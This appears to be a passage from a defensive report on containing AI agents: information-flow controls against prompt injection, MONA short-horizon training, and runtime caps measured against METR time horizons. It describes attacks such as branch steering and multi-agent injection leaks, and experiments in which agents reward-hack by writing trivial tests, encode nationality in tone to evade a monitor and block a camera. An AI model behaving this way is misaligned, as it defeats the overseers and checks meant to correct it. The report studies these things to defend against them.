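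OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts the third part of the trifecta, the ability to send data out. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode reached personal accounts in June 2026 (Willison, 2026). It does not prevent prompt injection, so a command in a stored page can still distort an answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that data may still escape through connected apps, and calls the loss of agent features significant.

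### Labels on data

These rules apply to a whole session, so an agent that has read one untrusted email can no longer send anything, even an unrelated note. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks only the flows those labels forbid.

The best-known example for AI agents is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through one of its examples. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

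1. A planning model reads the request, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the notes, find the document's name, find Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the notes and everything taken from them in variables, and never shows their contents to the planner.
3. When the program needs something from the text of the notes, the interpreter gives them to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and can only return a value such as an email address.
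4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Any value derived from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in advance. It then allows the action, refuses it or asks the user.

The first three steps follow a design that Willison proposed in 2023. The DeepMind researchers found a gap in it. Someone who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan but can replace Bob's address, so the correct plan sends the document to the wrong person. The labels close this gap by recording that the address came from the notes, so the interpreter can ask the user before sending.

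Combining labels takes very little mathematics. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent answers his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

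so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. No attacker is involved here, and the rule still prevents a leak.

### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan. If someone has also written suitable policies, it guarantees that data goes only where those policies allow. Neither guarantee depends on a model recognising an attack.

Later researchers have measured how CaMeL affects task completion and text use, often on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated email, banking, chat and travel services. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a survey first released in 2025, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of undefended agents. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun through an adapter in which CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks. SecureClaw, a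 rival system, completed 59. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median task.

CaMeL seems to reduce stronger models' performance less. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a result showed that the task needed an extra step, the program could not add one.

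In the same researchers' attack tests, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. There is still a reason to accept CaMeL's 13-point loss, because real attackers adapt to their target, unlike benchmark attacks. Anthropic reports that single attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on another benchmark, but the rate rose to 5 or 6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts, which is too high for an agent that reads email from strangers every few minutes.

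Several later systems try to provide protection while limiting the agent's usefulness less. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planner work one step at a time. The planner may read a hidden variable, but after that its decisions count as untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies.

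In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because an undefended agent needs a person to approve its important actions. They counted the tasks that agents could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also prompt the user to vouch for data once, so an email listing ten errands takes one approval instead of ten. Given Anthropic's experience with permission requests, counting tasks finished without approvals seems a better measure than task completion alone.

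CaMeL checks each action only when it comes up, while *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent starts work. If a policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer, and the plan contains no approval step, CaMeLoT sends the plan back for repair.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out responses to every screen it could foresee. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Policies also help less, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

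### What the guarantee leaves out

An attacker who can't add actions to a plan may still be able to choose between those already in it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. If the plan contains "if the invoice is overdue, pay it now", a false date in the invoice is enough to trigger the payment. A policy on payments might catch this, but the guarantee that an attacker can't add actions doesn't prevent it.

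The guarantee also fails when agents give one another work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its instructions to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent therefore obeyed a command hidden in the database and sent private data to an outsider. The coordinator had recombined the separated capabilities through the ordinary work of passing on a summary. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any group of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one of the group's tools returns untrusted data.

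Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner never sees. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with the two channels. Adding the second channel lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

Some leaks are of the kind Lampson described. CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when a value reveals which branch the program took, and the pattern of failures can carry information when CaMeL retries a failed program. The labels also have to be right. Microsoft began shipping FIDES as an experimental feature in May 2026, and its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. The opposite default would be safer but would block more harmless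 work.

The largest gap for capability isolation is that all these systems trust the planner. They protect a well-meaning model from bad data, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly leave malicious user instructions, poisoned tool descriptions and the model's own errors out of scope. One standard policy in their paper permits any action that the planner chose before it read anything untrusted. A planner with its own aims would pass that check. Designers who doubt the planner should apply the rule about permitted readers to every outgoing message, regardless of what the planner has read. The interpreter would then also restrict a misbehaving planner, though only on matters the labels cover.

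### When an agent needs the access

These controls make an agent less useful because they remove access it needs. An assistant that can't read or send email, for example, is of limited use. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a set of secure designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, a limitation the researchers who proposed them openly accept. The controls also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

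Commercial pressure also favours more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its developers now routinely give Claude that much access because they get more done.

An agent with narrower access can still provide part of the value. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to it. Read-only access prevents damage but does little to keep data secret. A web search, for example, only reads, but it sends the search terms to someone else's computer. Microsoft's suggested rules therefore always allow read-only tools that stay within a closed system, but allow those that reach the outside world only when everything the agent sends is public.

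Access can also be limited to one task or a set time. This limits how long a stolen key works and keeps old permissions from accumulating. It protects much less against an agent that misbehaves during the task, since copying a customer list takes seconds. Per-task access works best when the agent also gets only the data the task requires, such as one customer's logs for one complaint.

Some tasks require an agent to read untrusted text, see private data and take action. Suppose the scheduling company wants an agent to deal with failed jobs. It has to read error messages written by customers' programs, look at private logs, and restart or move jobs. The company could split the work between a quarantined model that reads each error message and returns one of sixteen fault codes, and a second agent that acts on the code without seeing the message. Each message can then pass at most four bits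 to the second agent. A customer could still provoke the wrong code and have a job restarted for no reason, but could not make the agent do anything outside the list of sixteen responses. Faults that fit none of the codes go to an engineer, who can add a new code for any fault that keeps recurring.

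## Training a system to look only a short way ahead

Limits on search and data do not stop a system from planning, and planning is hard to filter out of the training text. Developers can instead shorten the optimisation horizon, so that training does not reward the system for acting now to gain something later.

### How ordinary training produces planning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts its parameters so that the actions that led to high reward become more common. Suppose a task ends at step *T*. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

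*r*<sub>*i*</sub> + γ*r*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + … + γ<sup>*T*−*i*</sup>*r*<sub>*T*</sub>,

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Later rewards count towards the present action, so an action that earns nothing now still becomes more common if it makes a large reward possible later. A chess program learns to sacrifice a pawn this way. Nobody has to write a planning component, because crediting early actions with later payoffs has much the same effect.

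Developers of language-model agents often don't discount future rewards at all. *From Outcomes to Actions*, a paper from July 2026, describes the usual arrangement for tasks with checkable results, in which the agent is rewarded only at the end and the discount factor γ is typically set to 1. Every step, however early, then gets its credit from the final result.

Short-sighted (or "myopic") training keeps only *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, either by setting γ to 0 or by cutting the sum off after one step. For horizons longer than one step, a cutoff is stricter than a discount because it ignores later rewards entirely. A discount only shrinks them, so a large enough reward can still outweigh all the nearer ones.

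Suppose the scheduling company trains an agent on a two-step task. The agent first writes a checklist of the jobs that the evaluator must count, and a reviewer scores the checklist. The agent then writes a scheduling rule, which the evaluator scores using the checklist. Leaving out jobs that are hard to schedule makes the second step easy. The reviewer finds such a checklist slightly incomplete, but doesn't see what the agent could gain from it.

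| Checklist | Reward at step 1 | Best reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Leaves out awkward jobs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With γ = 1, ordinary training favours the thin checklist, which earns 1.5 in total, over the thorough one, which earns 1.3. It does so for any γ above one third, where 0.5 + 1.0γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.7γ. Short-sighted training counts only the immediate reward, so it favours the thorough checklist, which earns 0.6 at the first step, over the thin one, which earns 0.5. At the second step it favours the best rule available, which earns 0.7. The short-sighted agent ends with the lower total, but its rule has to deal with the awkward jobs.

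This result depends on the reviewer's slight preference. If both checklists earned 0.6, short-sighted training would not push the agent toward either kind, and it would keep writing whichever kind it already tended to write.

### Approval in place of foresight

Without the reviewer, short-sighted training would give the agent no reason to write a useful checklist at all. Someone has to judge whether a step will help later. This is the idea behind Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method from Google DeepMind that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out and tested. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

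*r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>I</sup> + *r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>A</sup>.

The first term is the immediate reward from the task. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a team, but must judge the action without seeing what it leads to.

This training can prevent a reward hack that the overseer wouldn't recognise, as long as the hack's first move looks no better to the overseer than an honest move. Such first moves often look odd or pointless to anyone who doesn't know the plan. The system also looks less far ahead than the boxed myopic agent, which counts every reward until its door opens.

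Many developers already reward individual steps, a practice known as process supervision. That alone doesn't make training short-sighted, because they usually train the agent to maximise the sum of the step rewards. Such an agent has reason to make each step look good and also to set up a hack that raises later rewards. An inspector should therefore check how the training combines the rewards, as well as when the overseer gives them.

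Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about incentives using a causal influence diagram, which draws actions, states and rewards as points and the influences between them as arrows. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that its training maximises. For an ordinary agent there is a path

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> → *s*<sub>*i*</sub> → *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> → … → *s*<sub>*j*</sub> → *r*<sub>*j*</sub>

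from the action *a*<sub>*i*</sub> to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state *s* and every later reward. For a MONA agent, only the two current rewards count. It therefore has an incentive to control the state its action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward.

The proof is only a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from leaving later rewards out of the objective. The theorem also shows that the agent still gains by controlling approval, so it has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

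Two other results show that short-sighted training can produce a very capable agent. If approval equals the future reward that the best possible agent would expect, a perfectly trained MONA agent performs optimally. If approval equals the future reward that a human expert would expect, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. But in both results "reward" means the measured reward, flaws included. In the scheduling example, a reviewer who correctly predicted the second step's score and added it to the first would give the thin checklist 1.5 and the thorough one 1.3, so training would again reward the hack.

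### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards, including those for individual steps, and differed only in the horizon.

The first task was programming. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass those tests. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was mainly the fraction of tests it passed, and this reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran the training with ten random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training).

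After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests, so a developer who compared only measured rewards would have picked the wrong agent.

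The programming task was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the short-sighted agent didn't write trivial tests anyway, since trivial tests can be correct. Lindner answered that the grading model probably had some bias towards thorough tests, despite its instructions. He considers this realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests strange. This means MONA relied on a slight preference for good work, like the reviewer's in the scheduling example.

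In the second task, the same kind of model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

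0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Across five seeds, the ordinary agent exceeded this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4.

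In one run, the researchers also accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid nationality, and they suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training. An agent can therefore learn to conceal its reasoning even when nobody penalises openness, and a monitor that flags nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

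The third task, a simple game on a four-by-four grid, let the researchers test longer horizons. An agent had up to 50 moves and earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could score twice. The researchers based approval on the expected future reward of an agent that played as intended, and sometimes added random noise to imitate a poor overseer.

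With good approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera. With noisy approval, an agent looking one step ahead often failed at the game, and a somewhat longer horizon helped. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to do well but too short for it to learn the hack. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. Outside a toy game, though, the developer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

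Shortening the horizon does not always prevent bad outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 points, while one looking two steps ahead loses 91, because the second step that looks better leads to disaster on the third. An agent with a short horizon can also carry out the first half of a long hack by accident if that half earns a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues argue, plausibly but without a general proof, that such accidents are much less likely than finding a hack through deliberate optimisation.

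The researchers also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including coded bids, but always went back to competing. Because ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

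### Approval that depends on results

If a developer tries to improve the approval by checking what each step leads to, the approval can reward the agent for a later payoff even when the training horizon is one step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loans. They gave each summary to a separate, frozen copy of the model, let it decide, and used the score of that decision as the approval. The trained agent never received credit for its own later decision, but it still learned to convey nationality through tone because the tone swayed the frozen model.

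They describe a range of ways to produce approval, here from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer to finish the task | The agent learns only steps that fit the overseer's own plans |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | The overseer can misjudge the step |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
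| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality, and uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases. For the scheduling company, that would mean asking engineers whether a proposed change makes sense before anyone replays the logs. The company's search program works in nearly the opposite way, because it depends on measured results. The company can use both approaches, since the search returns a simple rule with no memory, while an agent that takes a long series of actions has far more chances to prepare something.

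*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study by an independent researcher, tested approval from an imperfect overseer. Heath first confirmed the original camera game result from data that Google DeepMind had released, without repeating the full training. The agent hacked in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Heath then replaced the calculated approval with a learned one, built from two small models that predicted intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the job properly in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the original approval.

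That is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath makes the same point and notes that most results come from a single seed and at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original. One of the two small models also learned from examples of the hack, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer needn't know what the hack looks like. Still, the experiment suggests that good approval will be harder to produce than a short horizon.

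### How large a step can be

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes passed even good tests by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long code. A chatbot that flatters its users is also hacking in a single step, since each flattering answer earns approval immediately.

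In the interview with Filan, Lindner advises choosing the largest step within which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up something that people could not undo. For example, a developer might stop a research agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Steps should get shorter as models get faster, because a faster model does more work in an hour.

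Developers can also count the immediate rewards for the next few steps and use approval only for what comes after. This tends to make the agent more capable, but it allows reward hacks that fit within those steps. It also needs fewer of the overseer's judgements, which are expensive. Lindner expects approval to cost more than short-sighted training saves in computing, although good approval of early steps can help an agent learn from fewer attempts.

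### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training an agent one step at a time does not necessarily make it short-sighted. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer approves each paragraph according to how well the finished book is likely to sell. The agent's best way to earn approval for the first paragraph may be to plan the whole book, so training that rewards only one step at a time can still reward thinking many steps ahead.

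This can be put more exactly. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the approval for action *a* in state *s*, and let *s*′ be the state that follows. An ordinary agent, which adds up discounted rewards, would find exactly the same actions best if its reward at each step were

*M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *M*(*s*′, *a*′),

the approval it gets now minus the discounted value of the best approval available next. For every short-sighted training scheme there is thus a long-sighted one with the same ideal behaviour. If planning helps an agent reach that behaviour under one scheme, it helps under the other.

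Ngo's novel example also shows how approval could reward an agent for starting a long manipulation. The agent might plan a book that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book and approves because it is persuasive or will sell.

When Filan put this to Lindner, Lindner agreed that such an agent could score perfectly but said that training is unlikely to produce one. Training changes a model by small amounts, so each small change towards the manipulation would have to look better to the overseer than an honest alternative. Filan suggested a case where this might happen. An agent that designs chemicals happens on one that makes the overseer slightly more agreeable, and each stronger version then earns a little more approval. Lindner's only answer was that he thought this improbable.

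Filan also pointed out that an overseer is most at risk when they can tell that the result will look good but not how the agent will achieve it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't reward the preparations for it, and one who understands how the agent will get it can refuse. Lindner thinks a person judging a plan by imagining it will rarely foresee the score without understanding the method. This seems less rare when the agent delegates. If an agent proposes hiring a contractor to raise profits, an overseer can easily believe that profits will rise without knowing what the contractor will do.

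The camera game provides some evidence that removing the incentive helps. Farquhar and colleagues started one set of training runs with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the hack out of it. Ordinary training on the same game would have reinforced the hack. So MONA can reverse a hack as well as make one harder to discover. The equivalence between the two kinds of reward doesn't undermine this, because developers reward results rather than writing rewards like the one in the formula. A mistake in scoring a result can then reward a whole chain of preparations.

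However, the agent in the game had learned only from the game. A language model has already been trained on text containing many plans before reinforcement learning begins, and training that doesn't reward planning doesn't penalise it either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a settled "character" might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. This concern plausibly applies to MONA too, because it rewards steps for their long-term usefulness.

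Ngo seems right that short-sighted training leaves an agent able to plan, and Lindner seems right that it removes one reason to use that ability against its overseer. This is a fairly weak form of isolation by itself, because a designer who needs the agent to be unable to carry out a long plan has to restrict something else.

### Strategies that nobody would approve in advance

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. The standard example is Move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have seen its value.

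Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less clear. Lee thought for a long time before replying, and commentators found the move unusual but not foolish. A good amateur would probably have rejected it, but a top professional, or several experts debating it, might have approved. Some opening moves discovered by Go programs are harder to appreciate, but people often see the point after following them for about ten moves, in a game of about two hundred. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of an amateur-level program to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea. The experiment would measure how much performance is lost by training on approval, which people otherwise have to guess.

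Short-sighted training should sacrifice less capability where people can recognise a good idea that they could not have had. Lindner often sees research proposals that he would approve at once but would not have thought of. He expects short-sighted training to produce research assistants well above human level, though perhaps less capable than those ordinary training could produce with a perfect reward.

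In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most hacks. They made an exception for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They also warned that anyone who rewards an agent for satisfying a monitor should avoid a full-length horizon, or expect the agent to learn to hide its reasoning. In June 2025, Lindner said his main regret about the project was that it had no realistic demonstration. The project's evidence for language models is limited to two-step tasks.

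### From short tasks to long ones

Developers have meanwhile been trying to build agents that can complete longer tasks. Some of their methods show that a model doesn't need long-range rewards to become good at long tasks.

Part of this follows from how errors compound. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If training only on single steps raises its accuracy to 99.9%, that probability rises to about 90%, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from about 69 steps to about 690.

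Accuracy may also fall as a task goes on, for instance because the model loses track of a long text. *h1* (2025) separates this effect from single-step errors mathematically. In its analysis, *p* is the model's reliability on a single step, and σ<sub>*j*</sub> is how reliably it copes with the task's length at step *j*. The analysis assumes that training on tasks shorter than *j* steps can improve *p* but not σ<sub>*j*</sub>. If so, training on short tasks lets a model do longer ones, but only until errors caused by length become the main limit. A developer would have to test whether the assumption holds for a particular model.

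Practical systems combine short and long training. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for tasks too long to fit in the text a model can read at once. The agent first learned to imitate pieces cut from long examples, then went through reinforcement learning with gradually extended time limits. It did much better than strong rivals on extremely long tasks, and also improved on other programming work. Because it completed both stages before the test, the result doesn't show how well it would have done after training on the short pieces alone.

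Rewarding parts of a task can work better than rewarding only the final result. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward a model for each segment in which it makes progress, using one worked example per task as a guide. Segment rewards improved the model's performance on extremely hard mathematics problems, where rewarding only the final answer produced no improvement. Developers may therefore adopt step-by-step rewards for reasons unrelated to safety. However, Fu and colleagues designed their method to lead to the same behaviour as rewarding the final result, only faster, so it would not remove the incentive to prepare a hack.

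A developer can therefore infer little from a short optimisation horizon about how long a task the agent can complete. The scheduling company has to measure that separately, and if the agent can complete tasks that are too long, the company has to limit how long it may run.

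## Limiting how long a running system can pursue a task

An operator can limit a running system's persistence without changing the model, so a company that can't use a training method like MONA because it rents its models can still do this.

Suppose the scheduling company wants an agent to rewrite its log-replay simulator in a faster programming language, a job that would take an engineer about 40 hours. The agent needs no customer data, and comparing the new simulator's results with the old one's is a good test, since they should match. But the agent has to run programs for hours unsupervised, which gives it many chances to do something the company doesn't want.

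### What each limit prevents and what it costs

The simplest limit is a cap on steps, time or spending. A step is one action, such as running a command. A time cap stops an agent that someone started and forgot about. A step cap limits how many things the agent tries, although an agent that writes a script can try a thousand things in one step. A spending cap also covers extra copies of the model that the agent starts, if they all charge the same account.

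A program outside the sandbox should do the counting, because the agent might be able to change a counter inside it. By the logic of Lampson's transitivity rule, anything the agent starts must also stop when the agent does. Otherwise, if the agent scheduled a script for midnight, the script would run even after the agent's session had ended. Caps waste work when they stop the agent in the middle of a change, but the company can limit the waste by saving a copy of the code whenever it passes the tests.

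A reset deletes the agent's virtual machine after each task and starts the next task on a fresh one. This removes leftover programs, altered settings and planted files, even if nobody knew about them. It also deletes the tools the agent installed and any unsaved work.

Some agents keep notes outside the virtual machine, so the company must also decide whether to let them keep memory between sessions. Without it, an agent can't learn about its barriers over many sessions, and an injected command can't carry over to a later session through its notes. But the agent also forgets which fixes it has tried, and may spend the start of every session trying them again.

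An expiring credential, like the session tokens in Claude Cowork, limits how long the agent or a thief can use it. If the credential expires during a long test run, the run may fail and the agent has to repeat it. Letting the agent renew its own credential would solve this, but would also remove the protection.

At a stop for review, the agent waits for a person to check its work. The reviewer can notice that the work is going in the wrong direction and block a step that can't be undone. The main drawback is delay. If the agent stops at six in the evening and the engineer arrives at nine the next morning, the company loses fifteen hours. Frequent stops also make the checks worse, since Anthropic found that people paid less attention as approval requests multiplied. Stopping whenever a part of the simulator first passes its tests would probably work better than stopping every twenty minutes.

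### Measuring how long a task the agent can finish

It is hard to choose a cap without knowing how much the agent could do before reaching it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the best-known measure of this, the task-completion time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
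2. An AI agent attempts every task six times. Software can score the results, and people check suspicious successes for reward hacking.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

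P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

With a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1 (a value chosen for easy arithmetic), the agent completes 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 9% of 120-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore not an upper limit on the length of task the agent can complete, and a 9% success rate is far too high if one success at a very long task would be a disaster.

The estimates have risen quickly. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the twelve-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

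Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set, Time Horizon 1.1, because the set has too few long tasks to distinguish the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those when it released the set.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the working-week figure is rough.

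Two reanalyses suggest how much margin to leave. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a twelve-hour estimate could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time hardly changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Evidence that a model manages only three-minute tasks is therefore little assurance that it will fail at thirty-minute ones.

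Models do much worse on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tasks that need judgement are part of the reason. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff reviewed evaluations designed by AI and found none of them useful.

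Containment plans are safer if they assume the longer time horizons. An agent trying to get past a barrier finds out immediately whether it has succeeded, and the work is mostly programming and computer security, so it is more like METR's tasks than like choosing a research direction.

### Human hours and running hours

METR's measure expresses a task's difficulty as the time it takes a human, not how long a model runs. A long run doesn't prove ability. As a commenter in a forum thread started by tdko points out, anyone can make an old model "work" for 30 hours by slowing down its output.

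METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Suppose the company's agent works eight times as fast as an engineer. Then

human hours of work = running hours × 8.

A one-hour cap lets the agent do eight hours of human work, a full working day. To limit it to one hour of human work, the company would have to stop it after seven and a half minutes. The whole 40-hour rewrite would take the agent five hours if everything went well. If the company switched to a model twice as fast and kept the one-hour cap, the agent could do two days' work before stopping.

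The ratio depends on the work. An agent writes code much faster than a person, but it waits just as long for the old simulator to replay a month of logs. The company should measure the ratio on its own tasks, and again whenever it changes the model.

Ten copies running in parallel could do 80 human hours of work in an hour if the work splits into independent parts. METR doesn't count such work as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A cap on each copy's running time doesn't limit the total work, so the company also needs a cap on spending or on the number of copies.

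### A model that kept trying

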